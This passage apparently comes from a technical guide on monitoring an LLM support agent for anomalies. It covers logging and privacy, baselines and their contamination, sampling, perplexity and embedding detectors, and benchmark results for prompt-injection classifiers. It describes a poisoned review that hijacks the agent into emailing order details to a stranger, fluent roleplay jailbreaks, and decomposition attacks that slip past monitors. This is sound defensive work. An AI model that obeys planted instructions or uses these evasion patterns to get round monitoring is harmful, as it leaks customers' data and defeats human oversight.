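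OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging the identifier and hash of each retrieved passage that reaches the model, and separately logging every addition or change to the search index. With both records, a reviewer can trace the stranger's email back to the poisoned review and to the account that posted it.

The format is still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved the generative-AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, where they have the status "Development", and that there was no official release as of 21 August. A company should record which revision of the repository its software follows.

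Mixed versions of OpenTelemetry's conventions can cause false alarms. OpenTelemetry advises that older logging libraries keep their old field names until a company opts in to the new ones. For example, `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` has become `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. If an upgrade changes the name and the detector still reads the old one, token use will appear to drop to zero while traffic stays the same. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes using Weaver, a program that checks emitted records against the conventions. Running a check like this after each upgrade would catch the mismatch.

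### The conflict over storing text

Shoppers type addresses, phone numbers and sometimes medical details into a support chat. If every engineer can search the log of those chats, the company will find it harder to keep its promise about order details.

OWASP's draft monitoring chapter, *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, limits logging to protect privacy. Its lowest assurance level calls for logging metadata such as the user, session, model version, system-prompt version and safety-filter decisions, "without logging prompt or response content by default". At the middle level, a company may log the full text only after it detects a security-relevant event, or with the user's explicit consent and a documented legal basis. OpenTelemetry also omits prompt and response text by default.

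HITRUST requires the system to log the exact input, the exact output, the account, the origin of the request, the time and the model version. The US Defense Department has a similar rule for programming interfaces, *The API must audit request and response details*, which covers the body of each message. Cloudflare's *Logging* describes a gateway that logs requests by default and can include prompts and responses, although customers can choose to drop the text of a request and keep the metadata.

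The privacy-first rule makes anomaly detection harder because the company often learns only later that a session mattered. The prompt detector can examine text as it arrives and save only the text that triggers an alert. But if the detector misses the first thirty sessions of an attack and catches the next one, the company will have the text of only that one session. Reviewers also need to occasionally read sessions that triggered no alert to find out what the detector misses.

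Four compromises are common, and each loses something different.

*Hashes* let the company find exact repeats without storing the text. If 300 accounts send the same prompt, the log contains the same hash 300 times. Microsoft includes a prompt hash in a sample log format, and OWASP suggests hashes as an option for tool arguments. But one added comma produces a completely different hash, so hashes can't measure similarity. They also protect predictable data poorly, because anyone with a list of customers' email addresses can hash each one and look for matches, unless the company mixes a secret key into the calculation. For the support agent, it would be more useful to compare each email's recipient with the shopper's address at the time of the call and log only "own address" or "other address".

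An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so similar texts have similar embeddings. The prompt detector can work from embeddings alone, but a reviewer can't read one to decide whether a prompt was an attack. Embeddings also aren't anonymous, because someone with the right model can often reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding. If the company changes its embedding model, it needs the original texts to recompute the baseline.

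*Redaction* removes sensitive details and keeps the rest readable. It works best on data with a recognisable form, such as card numbers. According to tianpan.co's *The debug logger that put your system prompt* (2026), which recommends that engineers label a whole field as sensitive when they create it, a redactor misses system prompts because they look like ordinary documentation. Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the tool replaces every email address with "EMAIL", the shopper's address and the attacker's look the same. Consistent labels such as "EMAIL_1" and "EMAIL_2" would keep them distinct.

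*Short retention* keeps the full text but deletes it after a set time. It helps little against slow attacks. If the company deletes text after seven days, a reviewer who discovers the poisoned review in its third week can't read the first sessions it affected. OWASP recommends forensic holds, which exempt evidence from routine deletion once an investigation has begun.

A sensible arrangement for the support agent would combine these. When a prompt arrives, the service would compute its embedding, language and request type, and keep them with the metadata long enough to cover the audit period. It would store the full text separately for 30 days, or longer for sessions under investigation, and only reviewers would have access to it. OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and keeping references to it in the log for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes.

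This arrangement could satisfy HITRUST, which lets a company retain and sanitise its logs according to its own policy. Read strictly, the middle level of OWASP's draft would also require user consent and a documented legal basis. A company that follows the draft strictly should accept that some attacks will leave no text to investigate, and say so in its definition.

### How long the baseline should be

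A longer baseline includes more of the service's rare but harmless behaviour, but it adapts more slowly when the service changes. The tool-call threshold of 1 in 1,000 gives a rough minimum size for the baseline. With 700 comparable sessions, a single occurrence exceeds that share, so the detector can report only calls it has never recorded. With 3,000 sessions, it can also report calls that occurred once or twice.

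Whole weeks make a better baseline than calendar months. A 28-day baseline weights every weekday equally, while a 30-day one counts two weekdays five times and the rest four. Neither will usually include the November sales. The company can compare a sale with the previous year's if it kept those records and the agent has not changed much since.

The time of day matters even more for the flag rate. Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 sessions in its busiest hour and 50 in its quietest. At the normal flag rate of 0.5%, the company should expect five flags in the busiest hour and an average of 0.25 in the quietest. A fixed threshold of eight flags an hour would raise a false alert in about 13% of the busiest hours, if flags are independent. In the quietest hour, an attack could produce seven flags, 28 times the normal number, without raising an alert.

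One solution is to give each of the week's 168 hours its own baseline, but four weeks of data provide only four observations of each. If the company groups weekdays together and weekend days together, it needs only 48 baselines, with 20 observations for each weekday hour and eight for each weekend hour. It can also divide the number of flags by the number of outputs, which corrects for traffic volume but not for changes in who uses the service at night.

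### Separate baselines by customer, language and task

Separate baselines can help for languages as well as shops. If a shop opens a Finnish website, a detector with no Finnish prompts in its baseline may flag almost every new customer. The tool-call baseline also depends on the type of request. OpenTelemetry has no standard field for this, so the company must add one.

If the company splits a baseline by shop, language and type of request, each combination will have few sessions. Forty shops, five languages and six types of request make 1,200 combinations, so the agent's 300,000 sessions in 30 days would average only 250 per combination.

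The company can instead blend a group's own record with the overall record. For a flag rate, one simple formula is

estimated rate = (*f* + *k* × *p*) / (*n* + *k*)

where *f* is the group's number of flagged outputs, *n* is its total number of outputs, *p* is the overall flag rate, and *k* sets how much weight the overall rate receives. Suppose a new shop has four flags in 200 outputs, a rate of 2%. With an overall rate of 0.5% and *k* set to 1,000, the estimate is 9 / 1,200, or 0.75%. As the shop's traffic grows, its own record counts for more.

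### Restarting after a change

A change to one part of the service does not make every baseline obsolete:

- After a change of model or system prompt, the tool-call and flag-rate baselines need to restart. The prompt baseline can mostly stay, because shoppers write their first message before the agent has answered.
- After a change of safety classifier, only the flag-rate baseline needs to restart. If the company still has the old outputs, it can run the new classifier on them and have a new baseline the same day.
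- After a change of embedding model, the company has to recompute the prompt baseline, because distances from two embedding models are not comparable.

To build a new tool-call baseline before a full release, the company can send 5% of sessions to the new version for a week. This gives about 3,500 sessions, enough to learn the common sequences but too few to estimate how often rare ones occur for each type of request. The company can also replay old sessions through the new version, using simulated tools that don't move money or send email. The replay is less realistic after the new version's first reply, because a real shopper might have responded to it differently.

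OWASP advises companies to log model releases and rollbacks, prompt updates and detector changes. A reviewer can use the dates to check whether a jump in the flag rate began with a release. The changes also need review, because an unexplained edit to the system prompt may be part of an attack.

### When an attack is already in the baseline

A baseline describes what usually happened, which may include an attack. Suppose 100,000 of the sessions in the 30-day baseline are product questions, and the poisoned review has been hijacking four of them a day since before the company switched on its detector. The baseline then contains 120 sessions in which the agent emailed order details to a stranger, or 1.2 per 1,000. The detector reports only behavior rarer than 1 in 1,000, so it treats the next such email as normal.

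The same can happen to an attack that starts later. The detector flags the first hijacked sessions, but if reviewers mark them "unclear" and leave them in the baseline, the alerts stop after about 25 days. Small baselines are easier to contaminate. For a shop with 2,500 product questions a month, three hijacked sessions are enough to pass the threshold. The prompt detector is even easier to contaminate because it looks for the most similar earlier texts, so a few copies of a malicious prompt can make the next copy look familiar.

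The company should keep sessions with unresolved alerts out of the baseline, and add new sessions only after reviewers have had time to examine them, perhaps a week later. It should include flagged sessions once reviewers find them harmless. If it permanently excluded every flagged session, the baseline would become narrower each month and the detector would report more and more ordinary behaviour.

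*Robust statistics* also help, because a minority of extreme values cannot move them far. Suppose the company has counts of flagged outputs for the hour after 2 p.m. on 28 days. On the 21 ordinary days, the count was 2 on three days, 3 on five days, 4 on five days, 5 on five days and 6 on three days. On the other seven days, an attack raised it to 40.

A common threshold is the mean plus three standard deviations. The ordinary days alone would give a threshold of about 8. Including the attack raises the mean to 13 and the threshold to about 60, so another day with 40 flags would not trigger an alert.

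The *median*, the middle value, is only 5 with the attack included. To measure the spread, the company can take each day's distance from the median and find the median of those distances, which is 2 here. Multiplying this by 1.48 gives about 3, which is comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. A threshold set at the median plus three times this spread is about 14, so the detector would still report the attack.

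This method fails once the attack covers more than half of the days. It also doesn't directly help with rare tool calls, because the company counts those instead of averaging daily values. For these calls, the company can calculate the share separately for each shop and take the median across all forty, so an attack on a few shops has little effect.

The company also needs a *held-out clean period*, a set of records that reviewers have examined closely and that the company does not update with new traffic. Before adopting a new baseline, the company compares it with this period. If emails to outside addresses have risen from 1 in 50,000 sessions to 1 in 900, someone must explain the increase before the company adopts the new baseline. Reviewers can never be certain that a real period was clean, and traffic from staff tests is cleaner but unlike that of real shoppers. A held-out period becomes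 less useful as the agent changes, so the company must replace it from time to time.

### What sampling misses

Companies often keep or examine only a sample of their logs to save money. Sampling works well for common behaviour but badly for rare attacks. If a company examines each session with probability *s*, the chance that it misses all *m* sessions of an attack is (1 − *s*)^*m*. With a 1% sample, the chance of missing every session of a 50-session attack is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

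| Share of sessions examined | Attack of 10 sessions missed entirely | Attack of 50 sessions missed entirely | Attack of 200 sessions missed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | less than 0.01% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because a sampled session still has to look suspicious to whoever examines it. The 1% sample has only about a 9% chance of including two or more of the 50 sessions, enough to notice a pattern.

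The company must also sample whole sessions rather than individual tool calls. If it keeps each call independently with a probability of 10%, it will have all three calls of a three-call sequence only once in 1,000 times. It should choose which sessions to keep after they end. OpenTelemetry's list of fields that should be available to a sampler at the start of a model call includes the provider and the requested model, but nothing that would reveal fifty lookups later in the session.

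A better approach is to run the detectors on every session, keep all sessions that include a refund, an outside email or a classifier flag, and sample the rest at random. The company must then correct for the uneven sampling when it builds a baseline. Suppose 500 of 10,000 sessions include a refund, and the company keeps all of those and 1% of the others. The stored log contains 595 sessions, of which 84% include a refund, although the true share is 5%. To recover the true share, the company has to count each randomly sampled session as 100.

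Sampling logs does not necessarily reduce how much private text a company stores. OpenTelemetry allows a separate function to upload prompts and outputs, and recommends running it whether or not the sampler keeps the span. This preserves the text of rare attacks, but a company that samples 1% of its traffic may be storing all of its customers' conversations without realizing it.

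## Unusual prompts: single outliers and shifts in the whole population

The company has to turn a prompt into a number before comparing it with a threshold. It can score one prompt at a time, which would find the Welsh poem. It can also compare all of this week's prompts with last month's, which could reveal a change in what shoppers ask about even when no single prompt looks strange.

### Perplexity

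*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The company runs a small reference model over the prompt and notes the probability *P* that it gives each token *x*ₜ after the tokens before it. For a prompt *x* of *n* tokens,

perplexity(*x*) = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's next-token predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

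High perplexity is a good indicator of one kind of attack. Some attackers use a program to search for a string of characters that makes a model ignore its safety training, and these strings usually look like gibberish. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which nearly 90% of the strings from one such program, GCG, had a perplexity above 1,000.

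A short string of gibberish can go undetected in a long message, though. If a complaint has 200 tokens with a perplexity of 30, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000, the whole message has a perplexity of only about 48. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind describes a version that averages over a short sliding window, so the gibberish still scores high. The paper also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally score high. For the support agent, pasted tracking links and product codes would probably cause most of the false alerts.

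The more serious weakness of perplexity filters is that they can miss fluent attacks, and many attacks are fluent. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules, from more than 40 public sources. In one, the model has to play plane crash survivors who answer each other's questions without regard to the law. A windowed perplexity filter flagged none of the 100 at any of five thresholds. The paper counts 3,000 records without a detection because it repeats the same 100 prompts for five thresholds and six models. A poisoned review in plain English would also get past such a filter.

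### Distance from past prompts

The definition of an unusual prompt given earlier uses distance in meaning instead. The simplest version is the *nearest-neighbour* distance. The company computes the prompt's embedding *e*(*x*), finds the *k* most similar embeddings in the baseline, and averages the distances:

distance(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ (1 − cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*x*ᵢ)))

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so an exact copy has a distance of 0. Setting *k* to 10 instead of 1 gives some protection against a contaminated baseline. If the baseline already contains one copy of an attack and the next nine neighbours are at a distance of 0.6, the average distance is 0.54, which is still high.

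The *Mahalanobis* distance compares the prompt with the average of the baseline, *μ*, and allows for how much the baseline normally varies in each direction:

distance(*x*) = √((*e*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose an embedding had two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 4 and 1. A prompt that differs from the average by 4 in the first number only has a distance of 1, which is ordinary. The same difference in the second number only gives a distance of 4, which is rare.

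This correction can greatly improve detection. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones and reports an AUROC of 0.733 for plain distance from the average and 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random harmful text a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A variant in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures a text's distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt, and flags the text only if it is far from both.

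Nearest neighbours suit the support agent better because its forty shops sell different things. The average of prompts about fishing knives and prompts about lamps may lie in a region where no real prompt falls, and a strange prompt there would have a small Mahalanobis distance. Separate averages for each shop would help, but the covariance matrix of a 1,024-number embedding has about 525,000 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from one shop's 7,500 prompts a month. However, the Mahalanobis method keeps only an average and a matrix, so the company doesn't have to store an embedding of every shopper's message.

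Long texts cause trouble for both methods. Many systems build a text's embedding by averaging those of its tokens. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives an example in which normal and abnormal texts have the same average, so the Mahalanobis distance can't separate them. Similarly, one planted sentence in a long, friendly review can barely change the average. The company can reduce this problem by scoring retrieved text a few sentences at a time.

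Measuring a prompt's distance from normal prompts finds unfamiliar subjects and languages, but it misses harmful requests that resemble normal ones. For example, "email me the last fifty orders" is probably very close to "email me my last order".

Ganguly and colleagues also built a stronger detector, T3, which uses three embedding models and several nearest-neighbour measures. It learns from about 40,000 prompts, all harmless. With its threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful texts, T3 flagged as few as 2% of harmless prompts when the harmful texts were offensive tweets. It flagged about 16% when they were direct harmful requests from AdvBench, and between 45% and 88% when they came from five other sets of jailbreak and safety prompts. The harmless and harmful texts came from different collections, so the 2% may mostly show that tweets are easy to tell from instructions to an assistant.

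### Trained prompt-injection classifiers

A prompt-injection classifier learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It doesn't need a record of the company's own traffic, and it can recognise a familiar attack however often it has appeared before. Recent evaluations suggest that many of the published results for these classifiers, which are often close to perfect, are misleading.

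Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 texts and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested each dataset with a probe trained only on the others. It probably fell because a classifier can learn to recognize the datasets instead of the attacks. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text length and position in the conversation were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on standard tests without using the model.

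In Fomin's direct comparison, a Mahalanobis detector was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than the trained probe. The gap was widest for indirect injections, which reach the model through retrieved text, as the poisoned review does. Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of indirect injections while flagging 0.4% of harmless texts.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) is the evaluation closest to the support agent. Liu tested fifteen detectors on the text that tools return to an agent. One set of tests used τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task, which gave 1,533 harmless outputs. Liu then added instructions to product names, where a marketplace seller could plausibly put them. The other tests used AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging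 tasks, and BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and code. The table gives six of the results.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged at the default threshold (AgentDojo; τ-bench) | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0%; 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9%; 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
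| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6%; 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5%; 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5%; 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1%; 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

For the last three columns, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in the same test. This favours the detectors, because a company would have to choose the threshold in advance.

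PIGuard did best on BIPIA, but it had trained on more than a thousand BIPIA texts. On AgentDojo it missed nearly every attack, and at its default threshold it classified the message "Password updated" as an injection with complete confidence. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent tests. Its training data contained none of their attacks but did include text in the same form, with instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. Almost every detector had trouble catching instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task. On BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of these and the next best detector caught 39%.

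False alarms also depend heavily on the subject of the prompt. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector whose F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, was above 0.98 on ordinary test data. It then flagged about 31% of 872 harmless prompts that mentioned security, system prompts or similar subjects. No threshold brought this rate below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher, because most of the false alarms had scores close to the maximum. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so an ordinary lamp shop should expect a much lower rate, though a shop that sells security cameras might not.

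Trained classifiers are weakest against new kinds of attack. The detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) caught 533 of 811 attacks and flagged 24 of 418 harmless prompts. In repeated runs, every attack it missed was of a type absent from its training data. Attackers can also adapt to a specific detector, but none of these tests allowed them to do so. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that no method was best in every setting and that a simple model based on word counts remained competitive on harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

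The company therefore has to run its own test. It can copy a few thousand real reviews and product pages, plant instructions in half of the copies, and measure the detection rate on that half and the false-alarm rate on the other. Such matched pairs are also good training data. Kale and Vishwanath added harmless versions of each attack conversation to the training set, which cut the false-alarm rate on conversations without an injection from 41–80% to 4–27%, depending on the model. With a threshold based on normal traffic, the probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

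Running a classifier and a distance detector together makes sense because a new kind of attack that the classifier misses may still differ from past traffic. But if the company scored one prompt per session, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100 false alerts a day, and attacks are rare enough that real ones would be hard to find among them.

### Changes in topic shares

A shift in the whole population is a collective anomaly. The simplest way to look for one is to sort prompts by topic and compare the shares. The *population stability index* (PSI) does this with a single number. Banks use it to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit model. If topic *i* has a share *q*ᵢ in the baseline and *p*ᵢ now,

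PSI = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Both factors have the same sign, so a rise and a fall both add to the index. Suppose the support agent's prompts fall into four topics:

| Topic | Baseline | This week | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product questions | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022 |
| Deliveries | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Refunds | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Account changes | 5% | 15% | 0.10 × ln(0.15 / 0.05) = 0.110 |

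The total is about 0.13. Account changes and product questions each moved by ten percentage points, but account changes contribute five times as much to the total because their share tripled.

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.13 would count as moderate. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes such cut-offs as rules of thumb that are hard to justify statistically. Other fields use different cut-offs. For example, *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, uses 0.2 as the cut-off for a significant change.

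The interpretation of a fixed cut-off also depends on the sample size. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of prompts roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are topics. For four topics, chance alone pushes the index above 7.8 / *m* about 5% of the time, where *m* is the number of prompts. With 50 prompts that limit is 0.16, so an index of 0.13 could easily be noise. With 10,000 prompts the limit is 0.0008, so 0.13 is certainly a real change. More topics raise the limit. For a shop with 250 sessions a day and 20 topics, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance on roughly one day in six.

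On a large service, by contrast, a threshold of 0.1 can miss an attack. Suppose an attacker adds about 100 prompts a day about account changes, which raises their share from 5% to 6%. The index is about 0.002, more than chance would explain but far below 0.1. The company can't use the statistical limit instead, because shoppers ask different things on Mondays and Saturdays, and an ordinary weekend would exceed it. It can set a better threshold from its own history by calculating the index for each past Saturday against other Saturdays, doing the same for the other days of the week, and choosing a value that normal days rarely exceed.

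A new topic has a baseline share of zero, and dividing by zero makes the index infinite. Companies usually replace the zero with a small number, but the index then depends on the number they choose. If a new topic takes 1% of traffic, it adds about 0.046 to the index when the substitute is 0.01%, and 0.092 when it is 0.0001%. It is simpler to report any new topic separately once it passes a certain number of prompts.

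### Comparing prompts without topics

Topic shares can't show a change within a topic. If refund requests stay at 15% but half of them now follow the same script, the index stays at zero. Two other tests compare the embeddings directly.

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues set out in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012), rests on the similarity between pairs of prompts. It uses a function *k* that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For old prompts *x* and new prompts *y*,

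MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

If the two sets come from the same distribution, old prompts resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the value is close to zero. To set a threshold, the company mixes the two sets, splits the mixture at random many times, and calculates the value for each split. If the real value is higher than 99% of the random ones, the difference between the sets is unlikely to be due to chance.

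Suppose the average similarity between old prompts is 0.4, and a scripted campaign makes up 10% of the new prompts. The campaign's prompts have an average similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to all the others. The MMD² is then 0.011. If the campaign makes up only 1%, the MMD² is 0.00011, a hundred times smaller, because it depends on the square of the campaign's share. The test is therefore good at finding broad changes and bad at finding small attacks. It is also slow on large sets, since comparing 10,000 old prompts with 10,000 new ones takes 100 million similarity calculations. Using a random sample of each set reduces this number.

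In a *classifier two-sample test*, the company labels old prompts "old" and new prompts "new", trains a classifier on half of them, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be near 50%, the same as guessing. With 2,000 test prompts, half of them old, accuracy would exceed about 51.8% by chance only 5% of the time. An accuracy of 54% would be strong evidence of a change.

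This test is practical because a reviewer can read the prompts that the classifier was most confident were new. But it also picks up differences that don't matter, such as "happy new year" or a changed greeting in the chat window. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. A reviewer has to find out what the classifier relied on before treating high accuracy as a sign of trouble.

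### Patterns across sessions and accounts

Some attacks look normal until the company compares sessions. In a *burst*, many accounts send similar prompts within a short time. A hash finds only exact copies, so to find near-duplicates the company can compare overlapping sequences of three words. If two 20-word prompts differ by one word in the middle, they contain 21 different sequences in total and share 15 of them, a similarity of 0.71. The detector can then count the accounts that sent prompts above a chosen similarity within an hour. Innocent bursts are common, for example after a shop emails all its customers about a recall, so the reviewer should check for a shared cause first.

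A task that someone has split into harmless-looking parts is harder to detect. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this a decomposition attack, in which each part would pass a filter by itself. Attackers did this in an espionage campaign in 2025. Someone planning refund fraud against the support agent could ask three questions that honest shoppers also ask, each from a different account: how large a refund can be without approval, which items a shopper needn't send back, and what counts as proof of damage.

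Splitting a task works even within one conversation. Pratap and colleagues spread harmful requests over four turns, and these attacks succeeded an average of 42% of the time across six models, four of which had refused every single-message attack. A monitor that added up evidence of harm after each turn missed 87.9% of the successful attacks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a more encouraging case, in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were just given more history missed it, and only one that tracked suspicious signs as they accumulated caught it. The two results are compatible if each code change contained a slight sign of the hidden task, because a running total helps only when the individual steps contain some evidence.

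Attackers gain a further advantage by splitting a task across separate sessions. *Magnet* (2026) compares the same requests made in one message, over several turns, and in separate sessions with a new agent each time. Refusals made up a smaller share of failed attacks from each setup to the next. Splitting the task meaningfully raised the attacker's success rate for enough models, though not all, to justify monitoring a whole account or organisation instead of a session.

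Monitors that look across sessions help, but not reliably. The monitor in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) searched many conversations for clusters of harmful questions but still often missed tasks split between them. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching past prompts for ones that serve the same goal, even if their wording and subject differ. That method would suit the refund questions above, but the company would have to keep shoppers' messages and search them across sessions, and it may have promised shoppers to keep their messages only briefly. No one outside the large providers knows how common such attacks are, because the necessary logs are private.

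### Clustering usage

At the end of 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for studying how people use its models without staff reading their conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, and the system converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones. A model then gives each group a title and description that leave out private details, and the system hides groups that are too small. Anthropic reported that it had used Clio to find a network of automated accounts writing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

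Laboratories have since published more about ordinary use than about detection. Anthropic used Clio for its Economic Index, which began in 2025 and sorts conversations by the kind of work they involve. The same year, OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that sorted messages with automated classifiers. Both companies also publish reports on accounts they have banned. These reports describe individual cases but generally omit how many attacks the detectors miss and how often they raise false alarms. Another company would need to know both before copying the method.

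The company behind the support agent could run a smaller version every week. It would summarise what each shopper wanted, group the summaries, and compare the groups with last month's. For each group, it would record how many accounts there were, how recently they were created, and how many shops they contacted. A group of 60 new accounts asking twelve shops about refund limits would be worth investigating. If the 60 were long-standing customers of one shop, they would probably have just read its new returns policy.

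Clustering has three weaknesses in this role. Hiding small groups protects privacy but also hides small attacks, such as four hijacked sessions a day. The model that writes the summaries reads text from strangers, so an attacker can plant instructions for it as well. Finally, a cluster doesn't show whether its members are working together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that the same transcripts could come from one group that pools its answers or from several unconnected people. To tell these cases apart, the company needs other evidence, such as shared payment details or delivery addresses.

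### Whether unusual prompts are harmful

All the distance methods assume that harmful prompts tend to be unusual. Ganguly and colleagues go further and argue that an attack has to depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. That is true of machine-made gibberish, but it is hard to reconcile with the jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected, which are fluent English and still worked on two of the six models.

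Some results in *Trust The Typical* also count against the assumption that attacks look unusual. One of the simpler methods, a Gaussian mixture model, scored an AUROC of only 0.27 on AdvBench. A score below 0.5 means the method usually rated the harmful requests as more typical than the harmless ones. T3 scored about 0.97 on the same requests, so whether an attack looks unusual depends partly on how the company measures typicality.

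A change in the business can also make harmless prompts look unusual. With the 99.9% threshold, the support agent's 10,000 first messages a day should produce about ten alerts. Suppose an aquarium shop signs up and brings 250 sessions a day. If 40% of the first messages in those sessions are too far from anything in the baseline, the company gets 100 extra alerts on the first day, and none of them is an attack. A product launch can also cause false alerts, and it would change the share of prompts on each topic.

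The company can prepare for known changes by keeping a calendar of new shops, launches and sales. For a new shop's first two weeks, it can give reviewers a sample of the shop's alerts instead of all of them. It shouldn't switch off monitoring for the shop, because an attacker could sign up as a new shop. A trained classifier can keep running at its normal threshold during this period, since it doesn't depend on the baseline.

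Detecting an attack written in ordinary language requires evidence beyond the wording. A slightly unusual review may not justify an alert by itself. If the account that posted it is one day old and the agent tries to email an outside address soon after reading it, the three facts together are a much better reason to hold the email and call a human reviewer.

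## Unexpected sequences of tool calls

The poisoned review causes harm only if the support agent acts on it, in this case by calling `lookup_order` and `send_email`. A detector that examines those calls needs a record of which calls normally follow which, but it doesn't need to recognise the attacker's wording.

### System calls as a profile of normal behaviour

Security researchers developed this approach for ordinary programs in the 1990s. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) studied *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. An attacker who takes over a program still needs system calls to do damage, and will often make them in an unusual order.

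The method has two stages. The researchers first ran a program normally, slid a short window along its list of system calls, and recorded which calls came one place, two places or more after each other call. They then slid the same window along a new run and counted the pairs that were missing from the record. In their worked example, the normal run is

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

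and the window covers each call and the three after it. If a new run has "open" in place of the second "mmap", four of its 18 pairs are missing from the record, a mismatch rate of 22%.

Most of the experiments used sendmail, a program that delivers email. Forrest and colleagues sent 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as many normal uses as possible, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the record contained only about 1,500 distinct entries, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Three successful attacks on sendmail gave mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding the same mail to each other, gave a rate of 1.8%. The rate therefore couldn't distinguish an attack from an error, although monitoring under CC7.2 covers both.

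A record of artificial messages may not match real use. For a follow-up paper, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) also recorded the programs while real users were running them.

Forrest and colleagues expected the order of calls to be stable because a program's code rarely changes and makes its system calls at fixed places. The support agent instead uses a model that picks each next call partly at random. The agent also has only four tools, which allow 16 ordered pairs. In 300,000 sessions a month, nearly every pair will occur at least once for some innocent reason, so a detector that looks only for unseen pairs will stop reporting anything. The company therefore has to measure how often each pair occurs, which Forrest and colleagues suggested as a possible extension, using a Markov chain.

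### Scoring a session by surprisal

A *first-order Markov model* assumes that the next call depends only on the call just before it. The company counts how often each call *b* followed each call *a* in the baseline and calculates

P(*b* | *a*) = (count(*a* → *b*) + *α*) / (count(*a* → anything) + *α* × *K*)

Here *K* is the number of possible next steps, which is 5 for the support agent because it can call any of its four tools or end the session. The small number *α*, often 1, is added for *smoothing*. Without it, a transition that never occurred in the baseline would have a probability of zero, and any session containing one would have an infinite score. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to the traces of language-model agents, uses the same correction.

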